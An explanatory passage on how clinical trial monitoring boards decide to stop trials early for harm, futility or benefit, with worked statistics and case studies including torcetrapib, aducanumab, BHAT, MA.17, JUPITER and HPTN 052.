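Torcetrapib was a new Pfizer drug that raised HDL, or "good" cholesterol, by about 70%. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 7,533 patients at high risk of heart disease took it with a standard cholesterol drug, while 7,534 others took the standard drug and a placebo. The trial's monitoring board reviewed the data every month. *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) reports that on December 1, 2006, the board told Pfizer to stop the trial. By then, 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. A gap that large would occur by chance alone in fewer than one in a hundred trials.

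Pfizer's executives decided to end the trial the next morning and abandoned the drug that day, losing an investment of nearly $1 billion. On the Thursday, their chief executive had publicly called the drug potentially one of the most important developments for heart disease in decades. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), half the patients had been followed for at least 550 days, in a trial planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years.

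| | CAST | Women's Health Initiative | ILLUMINATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment already in wide use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planned time between reviews | Six months | Six months | One month |
| Main evidence when the board advised stopping | 56 deaths against 22 | More breast cancer and overall harm, but no more deaths | 82 deaths against 51 |
| Approximate excess per 10,000 patients per year | 580 deaths or cardiac arrests | 19 serious events | 27 deaths |

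The CAST board advised stopping seven months after it first saw a large imbalance, and about six weeks after it learned which group was which. The Women's Health Initiative board waited about two and a half years after it first noticed the heart risks. At the trial's average rate, about 40 women had a serious event during that time because of the hormones. The wait is easier to defend than that figure suggests, because the board was weighing several small risks against real benefits, and millions of women were already taking hormones. Stopping the trial in 1999, before any single disease had crossed its limit, might not have changed what their doctors prescribed.

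ILLUMINATE's board had an easier decision because it was hard for any benefit to outweigh extra deaths, and there were no prescribing doctors to persuade. The board also reviewed the data far more often. At the rate of harm in CAST, about 22 extra deaths or cardiac arrests would occur among the 755 patients on the two drugs during a six-month gap between reviews, and about four during a one-month gap.

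## Judging that a trial can no longer succeed

Many trials show no sign of harm and little sign of benefit. If the drug in the imagined pneumonia trial did nothing, its results would probably never cross a boundary in either direction, and the company would enrol all 4,400 patients. Boards can therefore also recommend stopping for futility. According to FDA, this saves resources and protects participants from further exposure to a treatment that may not work. A company may also be more willing to start a long trial of an unproven idea if it can stop early.

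Most of these stops attract little attention. On October 28, 2026, the drug company Geron ended IMpactMF, a trial of imetelstat in myelofibrosis, a bone marrow cancer. OncLive's *Phase 3 IMpactMF Trial Evaluating Imetelstat in R/R Myelofibrosis Is Discontinued* (2026) reports that the monitoring board had told Geron that patients on the drug were unlikely to live longer than those on the best available therapy. The board saw no new safety problems. The trial had enrolled 327 patients since April 2021, and Geron had expected the main results in 2028.

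Geron has not published any efficacy data or said whether a planned interim analysis prompted the advice, so outsiders cannot yet judge the decision. The trial's design may have made success harder, because patients in the comparison group whose disease got worse could switch to imetelstat if Geron agreed, which would have narrowed any difference in survival.

### The risk of a false negative

Stopping a trial for futility cannot produce a false positive, because the company does not claim that its drug works. The danger is a false negative, in which the company gives up on a drug that does work. False negatives are harder to correct, because an abandoned drug may never be studied again, whereas later studies may expose the mistake if doctors start using a useless drug.

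Suppose that halfway through the pneumonia trial, 132 patients on placebo and 124 on the drug had died. Z would be about 0.5. The death rate would be 0.7 percentage points lower on the drug, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 points lower to 2.0 points higher, so the drug might do nothing or might achieve the 3-point reduction the company hoped for.

If boards stopped every such trial with a Z of 0.5 or less at the halfway point, they would stop about 69% of the trials of useless drugs and about 4% of the trials of drugs that work as hoped. Roughly a third of that 4% would have gone on to succeed, so the trial's power would fall from 90% to about 89%. That loss seems small compared with the benefit of ending so many hopeless trials early.

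### Conditional power

Boards often describe futility in terms of conditional power, the chance that the trial will succeed under an assumed true effect. Conditional power is easy to calculate from the B-value, the running total of evidence. If the final threshold is 1.96 and Z is 0.5 halfway through, B is 0.5 × √0.5, or 0.354, so data from the remaining patients must add at least 1.606.

How much they add depends on how well the drug works. Let θ be the average final Z for a drug with a given effect, which is 3.24 for a drug that works as hoped in a trial with 90% power. Since B rises on average in a straight line, the remaining patients add θ(1 − t) on average. Chance makes the actual amount vary around that average with a variance of 1 − t, independently of the earlier results. The conditional power is therefore:

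CP = Φ((B(t) + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

If the drug works as hoped, the remaining patients add 1.62 to the final Z on average. The expected final Z is then 1.97, just above the threshold, and conditional power is about 51%.

If the current trend continues, θ is B(t)/t, or 0.71. The remaining patients add 0.354 on average, which brings the expected final Z to 0.71. That is 1.25 below the threshold, or 1.77 standard deviations, so conditional power is about 4%.

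Predictive power does not rely on one assumed effect. It averages conditional power over all possible effects, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. With a flat prior, which treats every effect as equally plausible before the trial, the formula is:

PP = Φ((B(t)/t − 1.96) / √((1 − t)/t))

The expected final Z is still 0.71, but the uncertainty around it is greater. Luck among the remaining patients contributes a variance of 0.5, and not knowing the true effect contributes another 0.5. So the standard deviation is now 1 instead of 0.71, and the chance of success is about 11%.

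| Assumption about the drug | Expected final Z | Chance of success | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works as hoped | 1.97 | 51% | Could the trial still succeed if the company was right about the drug? |
| Its effect equals the current estimate | 0.71 | 4% | Where is the trial heading if nothing changes? |
| Its effect is uncertain, with a flat prior | 0.71 | 11% | How likely is success, judging only by the data so far? |

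The 51% figure is optimistic because the first half of the trial already suggests a smaller effect than that figure assumes. The 4% figure comes from treating a very imprecise estimate as exact. Of the three figures, a board can read only predictive power as the probability that the trial will succeed, and only if it accepts the flat prior, which gives implausibly large effects as much initial weight as modest ones.

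A rule to stop below 20% would end this trial on the second or third calculation but not on the first. The percentage is also hard to choose because it should change as the trial goes on. Emerson (2022), in *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*, shows this with a rule that the biostatistician Scott Emerson often recommends, here for a trial designed for about 97% power:

| Share of data collected | Stop if Z is below | Conditional power, drug works as hoped | Conditional power, current trend | Predictive power |
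|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.11 | 72% | below 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0.32 | 65% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 75% | 1.26 | 59% | 14% | 18% |

At the first look, this rule stops the trial only if patients on the drug are doing clearly worse. Emerson prefers to judge a rule by how much power it loses and how many patients it spares. This rule, combined with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary for benefit, lowers power from 90% to about 88%. If the drug is useless, the trial uses on average 58% of its maximum number of patients, which would spare about 1,850 people in a trial of 4,400. Some sponsors instead use beta spending, which divides the permitted false-negative rate among the looks, just as alpha spending divides the false-positive rate.

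A careless choice of threshold can reduce power much more. *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) considers a trial that stops at the halfway point if conditional power under the current trend is below 20%. Even when the drug works as hoped, this happens in 9.2% of trials. The rule would stop the pneumonia trial if 118 patients on the drug and 132 on placebo had died by then. About half of the trials of effective drugs that the rule stopped would have succeeded, so power would fall from 90% to about 85%.

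### Binding and non-binding rules

A binding futility rule commits the sponsor to stopping when the results cross the threshold. A non-binding rule lets the board and sponsor continue.

The difference affects the type I error. Some trials of useless drugs have poor results halfway through but reach a Z of 1.96 at the end by luck. Stopping them for futility prevents those false positives. If the pneumonia trial always stopped at a halfway Z of 0.5 or less, its one-sided type I error would fall from 2.5% to about 2.35%.

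With a binding rule, the sponsor can lower the final threshold to about 1.93, which brings the false-positive rate back up to 2.5% and recovers a little power. But the 2.5% limit is no longer guaranteed if the board continues a trial that should have stopped. If boards routinely ignored the rule, the rate would be about 2.7%. With a non-binding rule, the final threshold stays at 1.96, and the rate cannot exceed 2.5% whatever the board does.

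Non-binding rules are common, and the small loss of power seems well worth it. A board may have good reasons to continue. For example, patients who enrolled later may differ from earlier ones, or secondary outcomes may look better than the main one. Gallo and Roychoudhury add that a board that continues past the threshold can look again when it has more data, and doesn't have to let the trial run to its end.

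### Bayesian rules

Predictive power with a flat prior is already a Bayesian calculation. Boards can also use the posterior probability of benefit, the probability that the drug works given the prior and the data so far. With a flat prior and a Z of 0.5, there is a 69% probability that the pneumonia drug prevents at least some deaths, but only an 11% probability that the trial will succeed. The drug may well have a benefit too small for this trial to detect.

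The answers also depend on the prior. A sceptical prior is centred on no effect, and an enthusiastic one on the effect the company hopes for. In this table, each carries as much weight as the data from a quarter of the planned trial.

| Prior | Probability that the drug prevents any deaths | Probability that it works at least as well as hoped | Predictive probability that the trial succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
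| Sceptical | 66% | 1% | 7% |
| Flat | 69% | 4% | 11% |
| Enthusiastic | 91% | 7% | 18% |

A board that stopped whenever the predictive probability was below 10% would stop this trial under the sceptical prior and continue it under the other two. The usual advice is to choose the prior according to which error matters most. The board has a strong case for stopping for benefit if the data convince even a sceptic that the drug works, and for stopping for futility if they convince even an enthusiast that the trial will fail.

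### FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods

In January 2026 the US regulator published draft guidance on Bayesian trials. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) deals mainly with the final analysis, though it notes that sponsors can also use Bayesian calculations for interim decisions. A typical criterion for success is:

Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability required. The draft describes three ways to choose a and c:

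- **Calibrating to the type I error.** The sponsor sets c so that a useless drug succeeds no more than 2.5% of the time, usually checking this with simulated trials. This suits sponsors who use Bayesian methods to run a complicated design or who have no relevant earlier data.
- **Reading the probability directly.** If the posterior probability that the drug works is 98%, there is a 2% probability that it doesn't, and the sponsor and FDA decide whether that is low enough. The prior then has to reflect the existing evidence accurately.
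- **Weighing the consequences.** The criterion takes account of side effects, how serious the disease is, and the harm of approving a useless drug or rejecting a good one.

A sponsor that wants to skip the type I error calibration needs FDA's agreement. It then has to show how the design performs under a range of plausible priors, including pessimistic ones. Measures of performance include Bayesian power, which is the chance of success averaged over a prior, and the probability that a positive conclusion is correct.

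One of Emerson's examples shows why that probability differs from 1 minus the type I error. Suppose companies run 2,000 trials with 80% power and a 2.5% type I error, and one drug in ten works. The trials will succeed for 160 effective drugs and 45 useless ones. Therefore 22% of the drugs that succeed are useless, even though a useless drug has only a 2.5% chance of succeeding. A patient taking one of the successful drugs would care more about the 22%. But that figure depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work, which nobody knows exactly.

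Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, notes that the statistician Frank Harrell objects to calibrating Bayesian rules to the type I error at all. Harrell argues that decision-makers need the probability that the drug works, and that mixing Bayesian and frequentist approaches causes confusion. But calibration guards against over-optimistic priors, and FDA warns that the prior matters more at an early interim analysis, when there are few data to outweigh it.

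The dispute matters less for futility. If the final analysis keeps its usual threshold, stopping early for futility can only reduce false positives. A board can therefore use a Bayesian futility rule without settling the dispute, but it still has to consider the risk of false negatives.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 its maker, Biogen, began two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE. They enrolled 3,285 people in the early stages of the disease and assigned them to a high dose, a low dose or placebo. The main outcome was how far patients declined over 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning.

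Biogen planned a futility analysis once about half the patients had been in the trials long enough to finish. Statisticians would calculate each trial's conditional power from its own results so far, but for the remaining patients they would assume the average effect across both trials. The trials could stop if conditional power was below 20% in both. Emerson, who later sat on the FDA advisory committee that reviewed the drug, found the wording of the threshold ambiguous. One version referred to the probability that both trials would succeed.

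Pooling was reasonable because two identical trials of the same drug should show about the same effect, and combining them gives a more precise estimate. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculate that pooling reduces the risk of wrongly crossing the 20% threshold from 9.2% to 4.6% in each trial. But if the drug works as hoped in one trial and not at all in the other, the risk for the successful trial rises to 17%.

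The results turned out to be very different:

| High dose compared with placebo | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Decline, data to December 2018 | 18% less | 15% more |
| Conditional power, using the average effect | 12% | 0% |
| Conditional power, using each trial's own effect | 59% | 0% |
| Decline, data to March 2019 | 22% less (p = 0.012) | 2% more (p = 0.83) |

The two effects almost cancelled out, so the statisticians were in effect assuming that EMERGE's remaining patients would get hardly any benefit, although its patients so far had done well. That assumption reduced EMERGE's conditional power from 59% to 12%. The board recommended stopping, and Biogen agreed and announced the decision on March 21, 2019.

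The calculation also relied on the drug working equally well throughout the trials. In 2017 Biogen had raised the target dose for the roughly two-thirds of participants with a gene variant that increases the risk of Alzheimer's. If a higher dose worked better, later patients would do better than earlier ones. Emerson thinks Biogen should have dropped the futility analysis at that point.

The analysis also used results only up to December 26, 2018, almost three months before the announcement. By March the trials had about 75% of their planned statistical information, and Emerson argues that Biogen should have looked at the new results before accepting the board's advice.

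### The approval dispute

After reviewing the larger data set, Biogen decided to apply for approval. It argued that EMERGE had succeeded because more of its patients had received the full high dose. At a meeting in June 2019, the FDA told the company that it would have been better not to declare the trials futile.

FDA's reviewers disagreed about the evidence. According to *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space*, the clinical review called the effect in EMERGE robust, while the statistical review expressed doubt that EMERGE still counted as an adequate and well-controlled trial with a positive result. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that the statistical review was given no presentation slot at the advisory committee's November 2020 meeting, but the members had read it and found it convincing. Asked whether EMERGE could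 serve as primary evidence that the drug worked, ten members said no, none said yes and one was uncertain, according to NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Approval Not Recommended by FDA Advisory Committee*.

FDA granted the drug accelerated approval on June 7, 2021, under the brand name Aduhelm. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a stand-in for patient benefit, in this case amyloid, while the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. Three committee members resigned in protest, as *Conventional Versus New Treatment* recounts, and regulators in Europe and Japan declined to approve the drug.

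Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug and later halved the price. In April 2022 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, restricted coverage to patients in randomised trials. After an 18-month investigation, two congressional committees described an "atypical collaboration" between the FDA and Biogen and called the approval process "rife with irregularities", according to Fortune's *Alzheimer’s drug approval by FDA ‘rife with irregularities,’ Congress finds* (2022).

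On January 31, 2024, Biogen (2024) announced that it would stop selling the drug and end ENVISION, the trial meant to confirm its benefit. The company said the decision had nothing to do with safety or efficacy. It cited the time and money ENVISION would take and said it had not found a partner or outside funding.

### Was the stop a mistake?

Whether aducanumab works remains disputed. Its supporters can point to EMERGE, where the high dose also did better than placebo on all three secondary outcomes. The FDA has since given full approval to lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, so targeting amyloid is a more plausible approach than it was in 2019.

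The case against starts with ENGAGE, where high-dose patients did no better than low-dose patients. That is hard to explain if the high dose produced EMERGE's positive result. Choosing the better of two trials also roughly doubles the chance of a false positive. Emerson calculates that EMERGE's p-value of about 0.01 should count as at least 0.02. FDA has historically expected a p-value below 0.01 when it relies on a single trial.

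The decision to stop looks wrong even if the drug is useless. Both trials finished recruiting in July 2018, so the last patients would have completed their 78 weeks in about January 2020. Continuing would have exposed those still taking the drug to another ten months of risk. That risk was not trivial, since about 35% of high-dose patients developed brain swelling, usually without symptoms. But doctors and patients would have had two complete trials and probably a much clearer answer.

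How much blame the board deserves is less certain. The rule was non-binding, and the board could see that the two trials' results differed. Gallo and Roychoudhury point out that EMERGE, taken alone, was on course to succeed, which is the opposite of what one expects in a trial that stops for futility. They decline to make a final judgement because they don't know everything the board saw.

Paul Aisen, who co-wrote the published report on the trials, and Rema Raman argued in 2020 that futility analyses are especially risky in Alzheimer's research. Gallo and Roychoudhury reply that giving them up would keep patients in trials of treatments that clearly don't work. Their answer is more convincing, because a more cautious rule would have avoided this mistake. Emerson's usual rule, for example, would have required conditional power below 1.5% in both trials before stopping, and EMERGE's was well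 above that even in the pooled calculation.

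## Deciding whether to stop when the treatment appears to work

In the imagined pneumonia trial, 90 deaths on the drug would barely cross the halfway boundary for benefit. If a hospital then reported one more death on the drug late, the result would no longer cross it. The board therefore has to ask how many results are missing and whether they are split evenly between the two groups. Pocock notes in *When (Not) to Stop a Clinical Trial for Benefit* that cleaning the data may justify a pause before any final decision.

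FDA also wants boards and sponsors to consider safety, how long the benefit lasts, and the results for important subgroups and secondary endpoints. These can conflict with the main result. The ASCOT trial compared two drug regimens for high blood pressure in 19,342 patients, a newer one based on amlodipine and an older one based on atenolol. The newer regimen clearly prevented strokes, but the difference in major coronary events, the main outcome, was not significant. After much debate the trial continued. It stopped some months later, when deaths were also significantly higher on the older regimen.

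An early benefit may also fade. In the CHARM programme, 7,599 patients with heart failure took candesartan or a placebo. After a median of one year, 260 patients on the drug and 339 on placebo had died, a difference that crossed the stopping boundary of p < 0.001, but the board voted to continue. By the end, after a median of 3.1 years, 886 patients on the drug and 945 on placebo had died (p = 0.055). This means that 626 patients on candesartan and 606 on placebo died after the board could have stopped the trial. Pocock, who co-wrote an account of the monitoring, thinks the decision to continue avoided an exaggerated claim. However, this is only one example, chosen with the final result already known.

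Finally, a board has to guess whether the result would change what doctors do. Morain and colleagues point out that health systems also weigh cost and competing priorities, so they may not adopt a treatment even if its trial crossed a stopping boundary. If a trial stops early and doctors don't find the result convincing, it may be hard to run another.

### BHAT

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, sponsored by the NHLBI, compared propranolol, a drug that slows the heart, with placebo in 3,837 people who had had a heart attack 5 to 21 days earlier. *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial*, by Friedman, DeMets and Hardy, describes how the trial's board chose the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, then newly published, partly because it is so cautious early in a trial.

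That caution mattered in October 1979, when Z passed 1.96 but was far below the boundary. In April 1981 Z was 2.34, just below the boundary of 2.44. A trial of a similar drug, timolol, had just reported a fall in deaths from 16.2% to 10.4%. The board still recommended continuing. Everyone in BHAT was at least six months past their heart attack, and there was no evidence that starting a beta-blocker that late would help, so the placebo patients did not seem to be losing anything.

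In October 1981 Z reached 2.82, well above the limit of 2.23. The board asked whether the remaining nine months could overturn the result. The limits match an O'Brien-Fleming plan with seven equally spaced looks, and this was the sixth. On that basis, the B-value was 2.61 and had to finish above 2.06. Even if propranolol had no further effect, the chance of that was about 93%.

The board based its own calculation on the number of deaths it expected. Friedman and colleagues report that stopping on this basis would raise the type I error from 5% to at most 5.5%. This is because only 5% of trials of useless drugs would produce a significant result if run to the end. If every trial that stops early had at least a 91% chance of reaching significance, at most 5% ÷ 0.91, or 5.5%, of them can stop early.

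The consent form had also promised that if propranolol proved beneficial, "the study will be stopped as soon as this is known", and some argued that this was a contract. The argument for continuing was that patients would take the drug indefinitely, yet very few had been followed for four years. Some members also worried that doctors would find a shortened trial less convincing. The board recommended stopping by a closely divided vote, and the NHLBI agreed. Over an average of 25 months, 138 patients had died on propranolol and 188 on placebo. The rate of heart attacks and coronary deaths was also lower on propranolol, at 10.0% compared with 13.0% on placebo, according to *A randomized trial of propranolol in patients with acute myocardial infarction* (1983).

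Later evidence supports the decision to stop BHAT. In 1999 Nick Freemantle and colleagues combined 31 long-term trials of beta-blockers after a heart attack and found that the drugs cut the odds of death by 23%. The benefit is less clear today, because most patients now have their arteries reopened quickly, and four more years of BHAT could not have shown whether the drugs help these patients. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes one recent trial, REDUCE-AMI, that found no benefit and another, BETAMI-DANBLOCK, that found a benefit.

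### MA.17

Women with hormone-sensitive breast cancer commonly took tamoxifen for five years after surgery, but many cancers returned later. The MA.17 trial randomly assigned 5,187 postmenopausal women who had finished tamoxifen to five years of either placebo or letrozole, which blocks the production of oestrogen. The main outcome was disease-free survival, defined as the time until the cancer returned or a new one appeared in the other breast.

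At the first planned interim analysis, in August 2003, after a median follow-up of 2.4 years, there had been 75 such events on letrozole and 132 on placebo. Z was about 3.9, and an O'Brien-Fleming limit at that point would have been about 3.3. On the board's advice, the investigators published the results in October, told the women which treatment they were taking, and offered letrozole to those on placebo.

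Bryant and Wolmark (2003), in *Letrozole after Tamoxifen for Breast Cancer*, accepted that the trial had followed its rules but thought stopping early had serious drawbacks. The trial was meant to study five years of treatment, and nobody had taken letrozole for that long. Deaths were 24% less frequent on letrozole, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.25), and once the placebo group switched to the drug, the trial might never show whether it saved lives. Long-term harms to the bones and heart were also uncertain.

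Bryant and Wolmark disclosed that they were running a similar trial, B-33, which the news put at risk. B-33 stopped enrolling that month with 1,598 of its planned 3,000 women. They also conceded that if they had obtained the same results, they would have released them in the same way.

Goss, Ingle and colleagues (2005) replied in *Randomized Trial of Letrozole Following Tamoxifen as Extended Adjuvant Therapy* with data up to the day the women learned which treatment they were on. Letrozole had reduced the spread of cancer to distant parts of the body, which is almost always fatal, by 40%. It also seemed to reduce deaths among women whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes (hazard ratio 0.61, p = 0.04). The result on distant spread answers the complaint that the main outcome was too soft well. The result on deaths is much weaker because it comes from one of several subgroups, and among women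 with clear lymph nodes, more died on letrozole (20 against 13). Letrozole also raised diagnoses of osteoporosis from 6.0% to 8.1%.

The worry about survival proved correct. Ingle, Tu and colleagues (2008), in *Intent-to-treat analysis of the placebo-controlled trial of letrozole*, found that 66% of the women still on placebo had accepted letrozole. Four-year survival was 95.1% in both the letrozole and placebo groups. Comparing the women who switched with those who didn't helps little, because the two sets of women differed in other ways. *Tamoxifen*, a commentary on such trials, notes that the women who switched were younger and more often had cancer in the lymph nodes. One such comparison suggested that letrozole cut deaths by 70%, which is hard to believe.

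More than twenty years later, *Extending the duration of endocrine treatment for early breast cancer* (Del Mastro, 2025) combined data from 12 trials with 22,031 women. Five more years of drugs like letrozole reduced distant recurrences by about a quarter, but establishing any effect on deaths would have required longer follow-up. This bears out both the board's conclusion that letrozole worked and its critics' warnings about the drawbacks of releasing the results early.

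### JUPITER

AstraZeneca sponsored the JUPITER trial to test its cholesterol drug rosuvastatin in 17,802 people without heart disease. Their LDL, or "bad" cholesterol, was not high, but they had raised levels of C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation. The main outcome combined heart attacks, strokes, cardiovascular deaths, procedures to reopen arteries, and hospital stays for unstable chest pain. The trial was to continue until 520 people had had one of these events.

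In a trial comparing rosuvastatin with placebo, the result crossed an O'Brien-Fleming boundary at the first planned look for benefit, and the board recommended stopping in March 2008. After a median follow-up of 1.9 years, 142 people on rosuvastatin and 251 on placebo had had a primary outcome event. Deaths from any cause were also lower on rosuvastatin, at 198 compared with 247 on placebo. But doctors had diagnosed diabetes in 270 people on rosuvastatin and 216 on placebo.

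Critics objected to the short follow-up because healthy people may take a statin for decades. By the time the trial stopped, the drug had prevented a main event in about one person in 82. *Identification and management of patients at high-risk for cardiovascular disease* reports a larger benefit, one in 31 over four years, but few participants had been in the trial for close to that long.

Critics also pointed to commercial interests, since an early success was valuable to AstraZeneca and the lead investigator, Paul Ridker, was a co-inventor on patents for CRP testing. In 2010 Michel de Lorgeril and colleagues questioned the results and the sponsor's role. *Recent findings on the health effects of omega-3 fatty acids and statins* emphasises that rosuvastatin had already failed in CORONA, a heart failure trial, even though it sharply lowered cholesterol and CRP.

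Defenders of the decision reply that an independent board applied a rule written in advance, and that the fall in deaths made it hard to justify continuing the trial. Experts disagree about how much protection a board gives. In I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* (2009), the cardiologist Robert Harrington warned that investors' demand for results can pressure investigators to stop. Steven Goodman thought sponsors were far less likely to compromise a trial's monitoring than its publication. The critics did not show that AstraZeneca had influenced the board's vote.

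In 2016 a longer trial, HOPE-3, tested half JUPITER's dose of rosuvastatin in 12,705 people at moderate risk. Over a median of 5.6 years, the drug cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 24%, so the benefit was real. The benefit was similar whether or not CRP was high. JUPITER could not have shown this even if it had run longer, because it excluded people with low CRP.

The trial's influence on doctors is hard to judge. *Trends in Statin Use in Seniors 1999 to 2013*, a Canadian study, found no significant change in rosuvastatin dispensing after publication. According to *Anti-Inflammatory Therapy in Coronary Artery Disease*, the 2021 European prevention guidelines did not adopt CRP testing, because it added little to predicting risk.

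### HPTN 052

The NIH-funded trial HPTN 052 enrolled 1,763 couples in nine countries. In each couple, one partner had HIV and the other did not. The infected partners still had fairly healthy immune systems, with 350 to 550 CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) per cubic millimetre of blood. Half of them started antiretroviral drugs at once, and the others waited until their count fell to 250 or they developed an AIDS-related illness.

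The board met on April 28, 2011, when the median follow-up was 1.7 years. Genetic tests had traced 28 new infections to the infected partner, 27 of them in the delayed group and one in the early group. The board recommended releasing the result, about four years before the trial's planned end. The investigators offered treatment to everyone in the delayed group but kept following the couples until 2015.

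The early release left two questions open. One was whether couples would stay protected for years, since people may stop taking their drugs or develop resistant virus. The other was whether early treatment helped the people taking it. They had fewer serious illnesses and deaths than the delayed group (40 against 65), but much of the difference came from tuberculosis, and the numbers of deaths were close (10 against 13). Once the delayed group could start treatment, the trial was unlikely to answer the second question.

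The case for release was still very strong. At the observed rate, four more years of delay could have led to roughly 60 more infections, although the number would have been lower as more people qualified for treatment. These infections were permanent and occurred in partners who were not receiving the drugs themselves.

The continued follow-up answered the first question. By 2015, the early group had 3 linked infections and the delayed group had 43, a 93% reduction. No linked infections occurred while the treated partner's virus was reliably suppressed. Another trial, START, answered the second question in 2015. Among 4,685 people with a CD4 count above 500, 42 of those who started treatment at once had a serious illness or died, compared with 96 of those who waited. The World Health Organization then recommended treatment for everyone with HIV.

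### Whom the board should put first

| | BHAT | MA.17 | JUPITER | HPTN 052 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main events, treatment and control | 138 and 188 | 75 and 132 | 142 and 251 | 1 and 27 |
| Average or median follow-up | 2.1 years | 2.4 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Events avoided per 1,000 people (or couples) treated | 26 | 22 | 12 | 30 |
| p-value | 0.005 | 0.00008 | below 0.00001 | below 0.001 |

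Pocock recommends requiring p < 0.001 to stop a trial for benefit. BHAT would not have met that threshold, yet its conclusion held up well. MA.17 and JUPITER met it easily and drew far more criticism. Their critics mostly objected to what the trials had not had time to measure, so a stricter boundary would not have satisfied them.

Disagreement with the boards is partly ethical. One view is that a board's first duty is to the people in the trial. Markman (2003), in *The needs of science vs the needs of patients*, writes that patients in cancer trials are vulnerable people, not data points, and often see the trial as their last hope. Pocock, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Stopping a cancer trial early* (2008), said that stopping is an ethical obligation once there is proof beyond reasonable doubt, but that too many trials stop without it.

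The opposing view is that future patients should come first, because a trial of a few thousand people may guide the treatment of millions. Paul Mueller, Victor Montori and colleagues made a similar argument in 2007. Stopping too soon can also do damage that is hard to repair, because other placebo-controlled trials may collapse, as B-33 did.

The BHAT researchers promised in their consent form to stop, and the MA.17 researchers promised in theirs to tell women about new findings on their treatment, so both boards had good reason to act. But consent forms don't settle whether a board should stop, because researchers write them and could instead ask people to accept a longer wait for a more complete answer. Morain and colleagues add that researchers may owe participants something different when the treatments are already in common use, since people could then get them without joining the trial.

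The conflict between the interests of trial participants and those of people outside the trial also varies more from trial to trial than the dispute suggests. In BHAT, placebo patients had little to gain from stopping unless they had another heart attack, while people outside the trial who had just had one could benefit immediately. In HPTN 052, delay would have harmed couples both in and outside the trial. The conflict was sharpest in MA.17, where women on placebo could avoid recurrences by switching to the treatment, but future patients needed the comparison to continue.

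Follow-up can continue after a result is released, as it did in HPTN 052, though the groups become harder to compare once everyone can have the treatment. Bryant and Wolmark suggested that protocols set a minimum follow-up before any early report of benefit, and that boards generally not stop a trial, except for safety, if stopping would defeat one of its main aims. In MA.17, waiting until the typical woman had been followed for five years would have meant about 60 more recurrences or new cancers in the placebo group, if the early difference had persisted. Waiting might still have been justified to learn whether letrozole saves lives and how it affects bones and hearts, but only if the women had agreed to this before they joined.

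## Estimating the effect after an early stop

A trial that stops early for benefit also tends to overstate how well the treatment works. Doctors need to know the size of a benefit to weigh it against side effects and cost. In the imagined pneumonia trial, the drug caused about 15 extra cases of serious bleeding per 1,000 patients. That risk is easier to accept from a drug that saves 50 lives per 1,000 than from one that saves 30.

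### Why stopped trials overstate the effect

Suppose many companies run a smaller version of the pneumonia trial, with 3,300 patients instead of 4,400, which gives about 80% power. Every drug really cuts mortality from 12% to 9%. Each board looks at the data once, halfway through, and stops the trial if Z reaches 2.80, the original O'Brien-Fleming limit for two looks.

The average Z at the end of such a trial would be 2.8, so the average halfway is 2.8 × √0.5, or 1.98. The actual Z varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. A trial therefore stops halfway if its Z is at least 0.82 above the average, which happens 21% of the time.

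At the halfway look, a typical trial has 99 deaths among 825 patients on placebo and 74 among 825 on the drug. With 99 placebo deaths, the board could stop the trial only if the drug group had about 65 or fewer. So a trial can stop halfway only if its result overstates the benefit by at least about 40%, and the trials that do stop overstate it by 70% on average.

The trials that continue did not have lucky enough early results to stop, so the data from their first halves understate the benefit. The data from their second halves are right on average, so the final estimates are about 9% too low.

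| | Share of trials | Average estimated fall in the death rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that stop halfway | 21% | 5.1 points | 70% too high |
| Trials that continue to the end | 79% | 2.7 points | 9% too low |
| All trials, counted equally | 100% | 3.2 points | 7% too high |
| All trials, weighted by number of patients | 100% | 3.0 points | None |

Conditional bias is the average error among trials that stopped at a particular look, which is 70% here. Overall (or unconditional) bias is the average error across all the trials that could have happened, which is 7% here.

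The error disappears in the last row because a trial that continues has twice as many patients as one that stops, so it counts twice as much. A board decides whether more patients join, but this does not change how well the drug works in them. With the patients from all these trials pooled, the death rate would be 3 points lower on the drug, whatever the boards decided.

The overestimate comes from selecting lucky results, and early stopping is only one way to select them. If none of the trials had an interim look and readers heard only about the 21% with the best final results, those results would overstate the benefit by 49%. If readers heard about every statistically significant result, the average overestimate would still be about 13%. If the boards had let the lucky 21% continue to the end, the overestimate in those trials would have fallen from 70% to 35%, because their lucky first-half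 results would have been averaged with the results from the second half.

The same selection exaggerates the harm in trials that stop for harm, and makes treatments look worse than they are in trials that stop for futility. These errors usually matter less to patients, since doctors are unlikely to use the treatment afterwards.

### Two reviews of truncated trials

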